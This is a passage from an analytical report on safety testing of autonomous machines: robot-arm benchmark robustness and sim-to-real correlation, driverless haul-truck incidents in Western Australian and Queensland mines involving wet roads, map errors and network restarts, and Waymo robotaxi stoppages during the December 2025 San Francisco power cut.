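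Zhou and colleagues tested a trained model that could pick up a bottle of salad dressing and place it in a basket. They then replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, moved it, took it away, and in another run replaced the instruction with "xxx". The arm made nearly the same movement every time. Nobody would notice this in the ordinary test, because the bottle is where the arm reaches.

The LIBERO-PRO benchmark changes the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the surroundings or the task itself. In its main position test, two to four objects trade places. OpenVLA and π0, which had both scored over 90 percent on the original tasks, failed every trial after the swap. A newer model, π0.5, averaged 21 percent, but its results varied widely between tasks. In the Goal group, it succeeded in 88 to 98 percent of trials on three tasks and failed every trial on at least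 five others.

Memorisation explains less of what π0.5 does. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) tested it on scenes in which the target object had moved by a known distance. π0.5 succeeded in 91 percent of trials at 7 centimetres, 60 percent at 14, about 10 percent at 28 and none at 35. The blind program would have failed at 7 centimetres, so π0.5 uses its cameras to correct its movement, but only near the object positions it learned in training.

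Some failures on LIBERO-PRO come from faults in the benchmark itself. When it gives the robot a new task, its standard software reads the instruction from a file name that still describes the old one, so a robot that follows the instruction fails. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent rerun in which π0.5's success rate on new tasks rose from 4 to 26 percent once it received the right instruction. They also found that at the longest displacement, half of the trials were impossible for any robot, for example because the object was out of reach or the basket had left the table. A maker that tests a tractor in simulation would have to check its test scenes for such errors, or it could try to correct faults that the tractor does not have.

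### Scores in late 2026

Newer models have surpassed the 2025 results on LIBERO-Plus. The best model in the original comparison scored 69.6 percent overall without extra training. *Is Success All You Need?* reports 85.7 percent for π0.5, and *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports 89.6 percent for a model that had not trained on the altered scenes. π0 scored 6.6 percent when the starting pose was changed, but this is no longer a general weakness. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2 percent under that change, though its model still has trouble with new viewpoints and large rearrangements.

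For safety, the failures are more informative than the successes. The ΔWAM model fails in 1.8 percent of the original trials and 12.2 percent of the altered ones, nearly seven times the rate. The failure rate of the model in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) rises from 1 percent to 17.5 percent. These averages cover thousands of scenes, but *RoboSeed* (2026) notes that LIBERO-Plus runs each altered scene only once. One run per scene is enough to compare models, but it can't show whether a robot always fails in a particular scene or only occasionally.

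Moved objects and new tasks remain harder for robots than other changes. LIBERO-PRO's overall score obscures this because it includes changes under which a memorised movement still works. OpenVLA, for example, scores 52 percent overall but zero on both moved objects and new tasks. Averaged over those two, π0.5 scores 11 percent and RageVLA 55 percent, and *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports 45 percent for its own model. Other new models have barely improved. When object positions are swapped, the model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) succeeds in 8.8 percent of trials and the model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) in 9.5 percent.

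In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general reasoning model by trial and error, without demonstrations. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. It succeeded in 57.4 percent of trials on new tasks in familiar scenes. The paper compares this with 0.75 percent for π0.5, but that figure comes from the original LIBERO-PRO results and is probably affected by the wrong-instruction fault. A comparison of 57 percent with 26 percent is likely to be fairer.

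The highest scores come from a system called ASPIRE, whose design is closer to the tractor's. A language model writes a program for each task, and the program calls separate tools for perception and motion planning. Singh and Kanjilal report that ASPIRE comes close to full success with the strongest language model, although its developers tested it on their own layouts and gave it depth data.

High scores on a known benchmark also become less informative over time. *Is Success All You Need?* describes a model called VLANeXt, whose developers compared many designs and kept the one that did best on LIBERO-Plus, so its score of 83.9 percent partly reflects preparation for the test. New tests help for a while. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds changes that happen while the robot is working. Even under its static changes to the Goal tasks, OpenVLA-OFT scores zero on 7 out of 22.

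### Simulated and physical scores

A simulated success rate is useful for deployment only if physical robots behave similarly. Researchers check this by running the same policies (trained control programs) in simulation and on physical robots. They usually report Pearson's correlation, r = cov(S, R)/(σ_S σ_R), where S and R are the simulated and real success rates and σ_S and σ_R are their standard deviations. An r of 1 means the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line.

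*WorldComposer* (2026) compares four kinds of policy, including π0, on three tasks, in scenes that differ from the training scenes by varying amounts. The correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.91, and most simulated scores are close to the real ones. This is good evidence that a carefully built simulator can predict real performance on tabletop tasks. However, about 17 percent of the variation in real scores remains unexplained (1 − 0.91²), and three tasks are a small sample.

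*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations between simulated and real performance, for four policies on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, routing a rope, grasping a mug and sweeping a pile. The policies did slightly better in the simulator than in reality, which could make a safety estimate too optimistic. All 20 starting arrangements per task came from the range used to train the simulator, so the comparison covers only familiar conditions.

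Correlation can also be high when the simulator is badly wrong. If three policies succeed in 90, 70 and 50 percent of simulated trials and in 50, 30 and 10 percent of real ones, r is exactly 1. A developer choosing between them would pick the right one, but anyone who relied on the simulated 90 percent would greatly overestimate its real success rate. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) acknowledges this and aims only to rank policies correctly. It adds a measure that penalises wrong rankings by the difference in the policies' real performance. A correct ranking is not enough to decide whether a machine may run near people, because that depends on how often it fails.

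Even the ranking of methods can change from one set of tasks to another. *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) reports that a new training method scored 85.15 percent on LIBERO-Plus, about the same as the 85.7 percent that others report for π0.5. On four physical tasks, the new method succeeded in 49 of 80 trials and π0.5 in 34. This is only a hint that LIBERO-Plus misses something that matters on real robots, because different teams measured the two simulated scores and the physical tasks were not copies of the simulated ones.

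### Training on varied scenes

In simulation, unlike in field trials, a tester can have a child run out from behind a truck a thousand times, at ten distances and in five kinds of light, without risk to anyone. Developers can also use the same scenes for training, and there is good evidence that this helps.

Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. But the new camera angles in training differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees. The training runs included no new starting poses, and the model scored 30.3 percent on tests that changed the starting pose.

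RageVLA also did poorly when the scene changed in a way that its developers had left out of training. Singh and Kanjilal trained it on 132,610 simulated runs with the objects and furniture in random places, and it succeeded in 59 percent of trials after a position swap, against 21 percent for π0.5. They did not vary the objects' colours and textures. On the Long tasks with restyled objects, the smaller of their two models scored 45 percent, while π0.5 scored 92 percent. Similarly, varied training would have helped Deere's tractor with moths only if someone had thought to include them.

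Skills learned in simulation can carry over to physical machines. Tang and colleagues trained their model entirely in simulation, then used it to pick up objects and line up blocks with a real two-armed robot it had never controlled. It succeeded in 60 percent of 30 trials, while the same model without this training succeeded in none. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42 to 75 percent. That is impressive for these tasks but far too low for a safety function.

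### From robot arms to heavy machines

The LIBERO scores do not carry over to trucks and tractors. The simulated arm stays in one place and handles dishes and groceries, with no mud, dust or people nearby. Haul trucks and Deere's tractor also take their routes from maps, satellite positions and rules. They are supposed to repeat the same path, and the learned part mainly interprets what is in the way.

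The method of testing is more useful, because a detector can also memorise places if its maker records the training and test images on the same farm. A tester can check for this by moving or removing an obstacle while keeping everything else the same. Camera position is especially important to test, because a knock or a repair can shift the mount on a working tractor. As with the earlier haze tests on person detectors, testers can trust a bad result more than a good one.

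A maker that wants to use simulated success rates as evidence needs to run its own machine through the same tests in simulation and in real dust, rain and mud. Tyre grip and braking distance matter little to an arm on a table, so a correlation between simulated and real results for the arm doesn't show that simulation can predict how a 40,000-pound tractor will behave on wet grass. Dangerous scenes are the best reason to use simulation, but nobody can safely stage them to check whether the simulator is right.

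As a partial solution, Laplante and colleagues propose using harmless machines as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Their series runs from a robot vacuum cleaner through a weed-killing robot and a robot lawn mower to a driverless vehicle, with tests at each step to show that the machines are similar. Their checklist for similarity covers surroundings, purpose, consequences of failure, algorithms and development tools, but not weight, speed or braking distance. In their worked example, the vacuum cleaner and the weed killer get identical entries, including the highest score for risk to people. They accept that matching the training data of two machines may be impossible.

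Paired real and simulated tests of milder scenes are probably more convincing for heavy machinery. A maker could drive a tractor slowly at a heated dummy in light dust, compare the result with the simulator's, and repeat this at several speeds and dust levels. If the results agree throughout, the maker has some reason to trust the simulator for slightly faster runs in slightly thicker dust, and less reason to trust it for conditions further from those tested.

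## Autonomous haul trucks in Australian mines: rain, maps and lost networks

Two driverless haul trucks collided after heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia on 16 March 2019, and tyre grip was the deciding factor. Jimblebar, which was not a trial site, had become the first BHP site to use only autonomous vehicles in November 2017, according to the trade news site Mining Technology.

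### The collision at Jimblebar

Most of the public detail about the collision comes from a statement by Andrew Chaplyn, the state regulator's director of mines safety, to the transport magazine ATN. An unloaded truck lost traction as a fast-moving weather system crossed the mine, and it slid into the path of a loaded one. The unloaded truck was travelling at about 14 kilometres an hour at impact, and the loaded one at 27. Nobody was injured. BHP told the regulator that it had not applied its speed restriction procedures to the trucks because the weather changed so suddenly. The procedures therefore depended on someone putting them into effect.

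The regulator sent the mine an improvement notice, a formal order to fix a safety problem. The notice required the mine to have adequate controls in place while the regulator investigated the collision and reviewed how the mine organised its work.

*Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) reproduces the entry on the collision in the regulator's public database. The entry adds that the empty truck left its lane and that the mine suspended autonomous operations. Neither account gives the truck's speed before it began to slide. That speed can't be worked out from the impact speed alone, because a truck slows while it slides. On level ground, a truck that slides a distance d and hits something at speed v₁ started at √(v₁² + 2μgd), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, a 5-metre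 slide that ends at 14 kilometres an hour starts at about 24, and a 20-metre slide starts at about 41. An outsider cannot tell whether the truck was going too fast for a wet road or the road was too slick for almost any speed.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents with driverless trucks in the database for January 2010 to May 2021. In ten of them, a truck lost traction on a road wet from rain or from a water truck. In February 2016, a truck on a freshly watered road braked hard, slid about 20 metres and stopped 4 metres outside its lane. In May 2018, another slid from wet ground onto dry, turned through about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side. By March 2019, a wet road was therefore an obvious condition to include in a test. In February 2020, after rain at an open pit, a driverless truck ran into the back of another on a ramp.

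### Grip, gradient and time

The braking formula given earlier, v²/(2μg), holds for level ground. On a downhill ramp, part of the tyres' grip has to counter gravity, so the braking distance becomes roughly v²/(2g(μ − s)), where s is the gradient as a fraction. The table assumes a ramp that drops one metre in ten and uses illustrative friction values of 0.6 for a dry road, 0.3 for a wet one and 0.15 for a film of mud.

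| Speed | Level, dry | Level, wet | Ramp, dry | Ramp, wet | Ramp, muddy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 3 m | 5 m | 3 m | 8 m | 31 m |
| 40 km/h | 10 m | 21 m | 13 m | 31 m | 126 m |
| 60 km/h | 24 m | 47 m | 28 m | 71 m | 283 m |

These distances leave out the time before the brakes take effect, and the dry figures are probably too short for a loaded haul truck, whose brakes may reach their limit before its tyres lose grip. The exact distances matter less than how they change with grip. Halving the grip doubles the stopping distance on level ground but multiplies it by two and a half on this ramp. If friction falls to 0.1, the truck cannot stop on the ramp.

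A planner can also solve the formula for speed to set a limit. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour needs 13 metres to stop in the dry. To stop within the same distance, it has to slow to about 25 kilometres an hour on the wet ramp and about 13 kilometres an hour on the muddy one. To choose between those limits, the planner has to know the current grip on that stretch of road, which a weather forecast does not provide. A truck can estimate grip from how much its wheels slip under braking, but by then it is already on the slippery stretch. Driving a test vehicle over the ramp gives an earlier estimate, but it applies only at the time of the test.

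The planner also needs to know how long a speed limit takes to reach the trucks. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck covers more than 3 kilometres in five minutes. If a controller takes five minutes to notice a storm, decide to slow the trucks and draw a slow zone on the map, every truck on the affected roads may already have driven into the rain at full speed.

Braking can also reduce a truck's ability to steer, because tyres have limited grip to share between slowing and steering. The regulator's entry on a slide in July 2017 describes a truck that was descending a curved ramp at 47 kilometres an hour when its rear wheels lost traction. Moderate braking slowed it to 9 kilometres an hour while it stayed in its lane. It then left its programmed path, which triggered the hardest level of braking, and it slid into a windrow, the bank of earth along the edge of the road. Somebody had overwatered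 the ramp, and the truck's data showed that it had operated as designed. A hard stop is the usual safe state, but on a slippery bend it can take away the steering the truck needs to stay in its lane.

All this can be tested before a mine opens its roads to driverless trucks. A water truck can wet a clear ramp in a few minutes, and testers can then brake an empty and a loaded truck on it at several speeds. A separate drill would start with a simulated storm warning and time how long the control room staff, on whom BHP's procedure depended, take to slow the whole fleet.

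### Whether machine learning failed

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the trucks' detectors missed or misread anything. The empty truck could have identified the other truck correctly and still slid into it. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) explain in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* that driverless trucks at the mine they studied could not detect that a road was wet. The trucks relied on traction control and on people to set up slow zones, whereas a human driver notices the rain, slows down and warns the others by radio.

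Haight and Burgess-Limerick think it is possible, and perhaps probable, that an alert, experienced driver would have recognised the danger in such cases. They add that nobody knows whether driverless trucks lose traction more often than trucks with drivers do.

The collision resembles the case of the over-watered haul road described at the start. BHP was familiar with rain, but the mine had no way to slow its trucks as fast as the weather changed. The collision is therefore a poor example of a neural network misreading unfamiliar images.

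An automatic rule that slowed the trucks when rainfall or wheel slip passed a threshold might have helped, and it needs no machine learning. A camera system trained to recognise wet roads could also give earlier warning, but unfamiliar inputs would again be a problem, since mud, shadow and spilled oil can all look dark, as wet roads do.

### What the code of practice required

Western Australia published its code of practice for autonomous mining in 2015, four years before the collision. (The regulator's web page for the code carries a 2025 date.) A working group of mine operators, equipment makers and officials drafted the code. In September 2014 the group held a workshop with the ISO committee that was preparing ISO 17757, the international safety standard for autonomous earth-moving machines, to keep the two documents consistent.

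The code's chapter on commissioning, the stage between installation and ordinary use, covers tests of the safety systems, of performance and of how the parts work together. WorkSafe Western Australia recommends that mines write down the procedures, record passes, failures and defects, and make each result traceable to the version of the system tested. But the chapter does not set pass marks or list weather conditions. It bases the test plan on procedures recommended by the system's builder, so a mine may not test trucks on a wet ramp if the builder did not consider that condition.

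The code's only example involving weather is a suggestion that a mine "cease operations during adverse weather", which it lists among the ways to avoid a risk altogether. The code does not define adverse weather, name the person who decides or set a time within which the trucks must stop or slow. Mining Technology pointed out this gap within days of the collision.

The code's wording also limits what it can compel mines to do. "Must" and "requires" mark duties that already exist in law, while "should" marks a recommendation. The commissioning chapter lists things that mines should address, so a mine that never tried its trucks on a wet road would not break any mandatory line of that chapter. A company that proposes a new mine must submit a project management plan to the regulator, including its plans for autonomy. The code treats the introduction of driverless trucks at an existing mine as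 a substantial change, but says only that the mine "should" submit an addendum.

The code can still serve in court as evidence of what people knew about a hazard. An appendix lists sliding and skidding among the risks of autonomous mining, along with natural phenomena and lost communications. After 2015, a mine in Western Australia could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen a driverless truck sliding into another vehicle. The prosecution would also have to show which precaution the mine should have taken, and the code offers little guidance on that.

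The 2015 code also rests on an older law, the Mines Safety and Inspection Act 1994, while the state's newer mining codes rest on the Work Health and Safety Act 2020. According to a government guide for businesses, ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, following the 2015 code will help a mine meet its duties under work health and safety legislation. The state's chief inspector of mines told a trade magazine in 2024 that the regulator was reviewing the code to align it with the newer law and account for changes in technology. WorkSafe Western Australia updated its page for the code in February 2025, but the page still described the code's aims by reference to the 1994 Act.

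In August 2026 the state's Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety published a separate code on mine traffic, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026). It defines powered mobile plant as any machinery with "some form of self-propulsion", which is broad enough to include a driverless truck. Its table of contents lists chapters on road design, signs, parking and emergencies but none devoted to autonomous machines, so mine operators still need the 2015 code for guidance on them.

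The traffic code does describe a firm legal duty. Under the state's mining regulations, roads and other areas where mobile plant operates are a principal mining hazard, meaning one with a reasonable potential to kill several people, and the mine must have a plan for managing it. The new code lists extreme weather among the risks for mine traffic. A mine with driverless trucks and no plan for wet roads would therefore have trouble complying with the regulations, even where the codes say only "should". The law leaves the mine to decide how slowly a truck should go down a wet ramp.

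### A road that existed only in the control system

Rain played no part in an earlier collision at Jimblebar, on the night shift of 16 August 2014. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes the collision without naming the mine, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify. A controller directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to position it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and loop were in the control system, but no signs marked them on the ground.

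A water cart with a driver was coming the other way. Its screen showed the assigned paths of the driverless trucks, but the driver was not fully aware of where this one was about to go. When the truck turned, the driver tried to get out of the way. The truck detected the water cart in its path, but at about 40 kilometres an hour it could not stop in time, and the two vehicles collided. The driver suffered minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

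The fault lay in the map, though better obstacle detection might have reduced the damage. The truck was following mapped roads that differed from the ones the driver could see. The regulator blamed inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. Neither a brake test nor a test on a million recorded images would have found this problem.

A trial at the working mine could have shown whether drivers would recognise a new intersection. Testers could create one in the control system, keep the trucks well away from it, and ask night-shift drivers to point out where a truck might turn. If the drivers could not tell from the road and their screens, the procedure would have failed before anybody was at risk. This check has to be part of every change to the map, because miners move the roads as they dig. For instance, the software could keep a new intersection closed until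 somebody has driven to it and confirmed the signs.

An appendix to the 2015 code lists this hazard, giving the example of a failure to turn a virtual intersection into an actual one on the ground. Similar mismatches continued. In May 2018, after somebody had entered a wrong boundary, an autonomous drill rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers saw it and called the control room, which stopped the rig about 15 metres from a staffed drill.

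Pascoe and colleagues report that after the water-cart collision, the industry introduced software that predicts where other vehicles are heading, so that trucks can slow down earlier. Even with this software, the water-cart driver would not have known about the turn.

### When the network comes back

A driverless truck needs a radio network and stops when it loses contact, which is a sensible safe state. In each of the next three incidents, the trucks stopped but became dangerous when they started moving again.

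*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state regulator, then called DMIRS, describes the first incident, in December 2019. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two trucks stopped. Both were still connected, but other vehicles nearby had lost communication, and the system did not allow the trucks to enter the "safety bubble" it kept around each of those vehicles. Staff believed that the two trucks had lost communication and could not resume by themselves, so they sent two operators to drive them away manually.

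Meanwhile, staff were deactivating the disconnected vehicles in the system one by one. When they deactivated the last, its bubble disappeared. The operators were about to board the trucks when the trucks sounded their horns twice and began following their previous instructions again. One operator climbed into the cab of one truck and took control, and the other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

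In simplified terms, such a truck moves if its network link works, its path is clear and nobody has suspended it. The operators thought a broken link was holding the trucks, but only a blocked path was, and their colleagues were clearing it. Suspending the trucks would have kept them still even after the path was clear. The operators did not notice the lights showing which mode the trucks were in, and the trucks did not detect a person about to board.

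Simulation is well suited to finding this fault because it needs only the rules by which the truck stops and starts, not an accurate model of dust or tyres. Five yes-or-no conditions (the truck's own link, its neighbours' links, a bubble in its path, suspension, a person nearby) give 32 combinations, which a computer can try in moments. The testers would have to include what staff do during a recovery, such as deactivating vehicles, because that released the trucks. They could then repeat the recovery on a test site by switching off the trailer and following the written procedure with nobody near the trucks.

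The second incident happened in August 2023 at Goonyella, a coal mine in Queensland. According to the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023), a driverless truck had moved into position beside an excavator when the mine lost communications. The excavator's operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. As the operator was returning, communications came back and the truck began reversing towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom out of the way in time, and the truck damaged one of the boom's hydraulic cylinders. Nobody was injured.

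Australia's Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* names the mine and reports that Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects. After a network outage, the truck resumed the job it had been doing, although the situation around it had changed. A test for this would interrupt the network at every stage of loading, put a dummy on the ground or leave the excavator's seat empty, and then restore the signal. Testers have to restore the signal because this truck would pass a test that ended once it had stopped safely.

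The inspectorate responded with questions for mines to discuss. It asked whether an alarm sounds before trucks restart, whether someone must first speak to every operator on the circuit, and whether an excavator could signal that its seat is empty. Mines do not have to answer these questions. Report 286 had already described trucks restarting near people more than two years earlier, in another state.

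The third and earliest incident, at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, shows that detecting an obstacle may not be enough to avoid a collision. According to a newspaper account quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, a driverless truck stopped while reversing because it had lost its wireless connection. When the connection returned, its lidar detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed still. It then reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that some kind of communications error had clearly occurred.

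Traditional functional safety focuses on parts that fail, so it is of limited use for the 2019 recovery, in which every part worked as designed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend adding methods that examine the whole system, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis. In this method, analysts list the commands that control a machine and ask when giving, withholding or mistiming each one would be dangerous. The list would include "resume", which is clearly dangerous when a person is standing beside the truck.

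They also consider the available standards and guidelines for mining automation incomplete because these pay too little attention to how people and machines work together. The criticism matters beyond Western Australia because the Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry body based in Canada, replicated the state's code, according to Australia's Mining Monthly. A senior inspector in Western Australia favours rules that leave the choice of precautions to the mine, while a union representative in Queensland wants the state's mining act updated for autonomous machines.

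### Counting incidents at one mine

Regulators publish individual cases, which don't show how common each kind of incident is. Todd Pascoe, who had worked on introducing driverless trucks in the industry, studied a mine's internal records. His doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), compared the causes of incidents with the experiences of people who worked around the trucks. His 2022 paper with McGough and Jansz gives the incident counts. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as Jimblebar.

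The records cover the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was switching from trucks with drivers to driverless ones. The mine's database did not label incidents usefully, so Pascoe read 1,223 of them and coded whether each involved a truck, whether the truck had a driver, what happened and what hazard led to it. That left 998 truck incidents, 566 with drivers and 432 without. The table converts some of the counts into incidents per million truck hours, using the average rates in the paper.

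| Incidents per million truck hours | With drivers | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries to drivers or technicians | 233 | 6 |
| Trucks failing to give way to each other | 127 | 0 |
| Poor road conditions as the hazard | 55 | 233 |
| Lost communications as the hazard | none listed | 76 |

Driverless trucks had about 10 percent fewer incidents overall. Even if the incidents were independent, the 95 percent range runs from about 21 percent fewer to 1 percent more, so chance could account for the difference. The difference in injuries is far too large to be due to chance. Drivers hurt their backs, necks and shoulders on rough roads and when excavators dropped heavy loads into the tray, and these injuries largely disappeared when trucks no longer had drivers in the cab.

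Road conditions caused more than four times as many incidents per hour with driverless trucks as with driven ones, and most often the truck drifted out of its lane. This supports the view that drivers cope better with wet roads, but does not prove it, because the control system has the exact position of a driverless truck's lane and so probably records small departures that no driver would have reported.

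The paper reports that the mine's overall incident rate fell by 91 percent, from 589 per million truck hours in the first year to 51 in the last. Haight and Burgess-Limerick repeat this figure, as does *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a white paper from the University of Queensland. But the paper gives the five yearly rates as 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, and the average for the whole period as 921. An average cannot be higher than every figure it averages, so at least one of these six numbers must be wrong. Until somebody corrects them, the 91 percent fall is weak evidence. The injury counts do not depend on the yearly rates.

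Pascoe also found that the mine had filed many driverless incidents under "financial" impact, so a search of the health and safety categories missed them. When nobody is in the cab, a collision can seem to matter only for its repair cost, but the next one may involve a light vehicle with people inside. Staff who search only the safety records will miss the earlier collisions that could have warned them of this risk.

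The public sees much less than Pascoe did. The regulator's database has 53 driverless-truck incidents for the whole state over more than 11 years, against 432 in five years of one mine's records. Part of the gap comes from the reporting rules in the 2015 code. A mine has to report a collision or a truck that fails to stop when commanded, and may have to report a near miss, but it doesn't have to report a truck that fails to start. The published entries are short summaries that often leave out why an obstacle-avoidance system failed. Someone building wet-road tests from them would have ten cases of trucks sliding to work with and no friction measurements.

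### The case for removing the driver

Haul trucks are dangerous to drive, and automating them removes the risk of a driver falling asleep or getting distracted. Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul-truck incidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. In the first eight months of 2023, Queensland's coal mines reported 25 collisions or unplanned movements of heavy machines in which the operator had a microsleep, a lapse into sleep of a few seconds. Of the workers involved, 80 percent were dump-truck drivers. Over the same months, the inspectorate received 31 reports of collisions, near misses and unplanned movements in which the operator was distracted.

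An empty cab also makes some accidents harmless to people. When lightning struck a driverless truck in January 2018, a tyre exploded and damaged the cab and other parts. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that this database entry is better described as a serious incident that automation avoided. Much the same is true of the truck that rolled over four months later.

Mining companies also report fewer collisions and near-collisions at their mines with driverless trucks. BHP reported in 2022 that Jimblebar had 75 percent fewer collisions than its mines without them. Rio Tinto recorded about 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at the others. However, most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia, and its mines there may differ from those elsewhere in their roads, training or reporting. Neither company released the underlying records with its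 comparison, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the trucks from that of the mine.

Taken with the injury counts from Jimblebar, this is good evidence that driverless trucks make haulage safer for the people who used to drive them. It is less informative about the people still on the roads in water carts, graders and light vehicles, who have little protection in a collision with a haul truck, whether or not it has a driver. In July 2026, a collision at Queensland's Peak Downs coal mine, apparently between a haul truck and a light vehicle, killed a worker, according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026).

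Drivers may also come to rely on the trucks to stop. In January 2018 a light vehicle in Western Australia failed to give way and passed less than 10 metres from a driverless truck, which had braked to avoid it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to brake, and note that the same behaviour could be fatal on a slippery road. By the braking formula, a truck on level ground can stop within 10 metres from about 39 kilometres an hour if the friction coefficient is 0.6, from about 28 if it is 0.3 and from about 20 if it is 0.15. A driver who has only seen the trucks stop in the dry season has no experience of how they brake on slippery roads.

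## Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, is the leading operator of driverless taxis in the United States. By December 2025 its cars had covered more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. On Saturday 20 December, a substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars had dealt with dark traffic lights in smaller power cuts, but this one affected far more lights, and many cars stopped and blocked the road while they waited for help.

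### How the requests piled up

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then takes a turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days after the power cut, a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. The car then waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for driverless taxi services. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

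Waits grow quickly once cars request help faster than remote staff can answer. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has per car, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, most cars get a quick reply. If 30 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting and the next one will wait five minutes. On a normal day, cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, so a modest staff can cope. A power cut makes many cars need the same help at once, much as thick dust can make several detectors fail together.

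Lost connections may be part of the explanation, along with the staff shortage. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. In its accounts, Waymo blames the backlog and does not mention lost connections, but extra staff could not have helped any cars that lost contact.

### Stopped cars and delayed ambulances

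Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Together these stops lasted at least 53 hours. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, Waymo's staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car.

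Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, there was fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stops as cars.

According to the same SFCTA summary of a city hearing in March 2026, at least 63 cars had to be retrieved. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency department told the hearing that its dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. Emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

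### Testing a car and testing a fleet

One car would probably do well in a test of a thousand dark intersections if a remote worker were free to answer each time, but that test would not show how 800 cars would do when they share the same staff. Waymo set up the confirmation step early in its deployment and says that it worked in smaller power cuts. Its accounts don't mention a rehearsal on the scale of the December power cut, which the company calls a novel challenge for the fleet. The 7,000 crossings all took place during that power cut, so they count as only one event in judging how the fleet copes with a blackout.

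Waymo could rehearse a power cut in simulation at little expense. It could start with the rate of requests from earlier power cuts and the number of remote staff, then turn off more and more simulated traffic signals until the average wait for a response became too long. The company would then know in advance when to add staff or suspend the service.

In Fortune, Philip Koopman, a co-author of the haze experiments on person detectors, calls the event an operational management failure and does not blame the cars' software. The timing raises some doubt about that. Requests surged at about 5 pm, minutes after sunset, when intersections without street lights would have been much harder to see. Waymo blames the length and scale of the power cut, but darkness may also have made each car's software less certain. If so, unfamiliar sensor data was part of the problem, and a rehearsal based on daytime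 request rates would not have revealed it.

Stopping is reasonable for a single car that is unsure whether to cross, since a wrong decision could cause a crash. But it shifts some of the risk to other people, and that risk grows with the number of stopped cars. Deere's tractor can wait in an empty field without getting in anyone's way, but Fortune describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who wrote about the event for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free one car before they can move another, which is difficult if they treat each car as independent. A parking space or the kerb is a better safe state on a city street, but a car has to keep driving to reach it.

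### Fewer questions to remote staff

By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there would ask for confirmation less often. The company told the city hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritize the most urgent problems.

The blackout marking should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks. Whether that is safe depends on how often remote workers had told a car to wait when it was about to cross. If they almost never did, the checks added little and Waymo can safely drop many of them. Waymo must have records of this, but it has not included the figure in its accounts of the blackout. Deere accepted a similar trade-off when it stopped its tractors from halting for birds.

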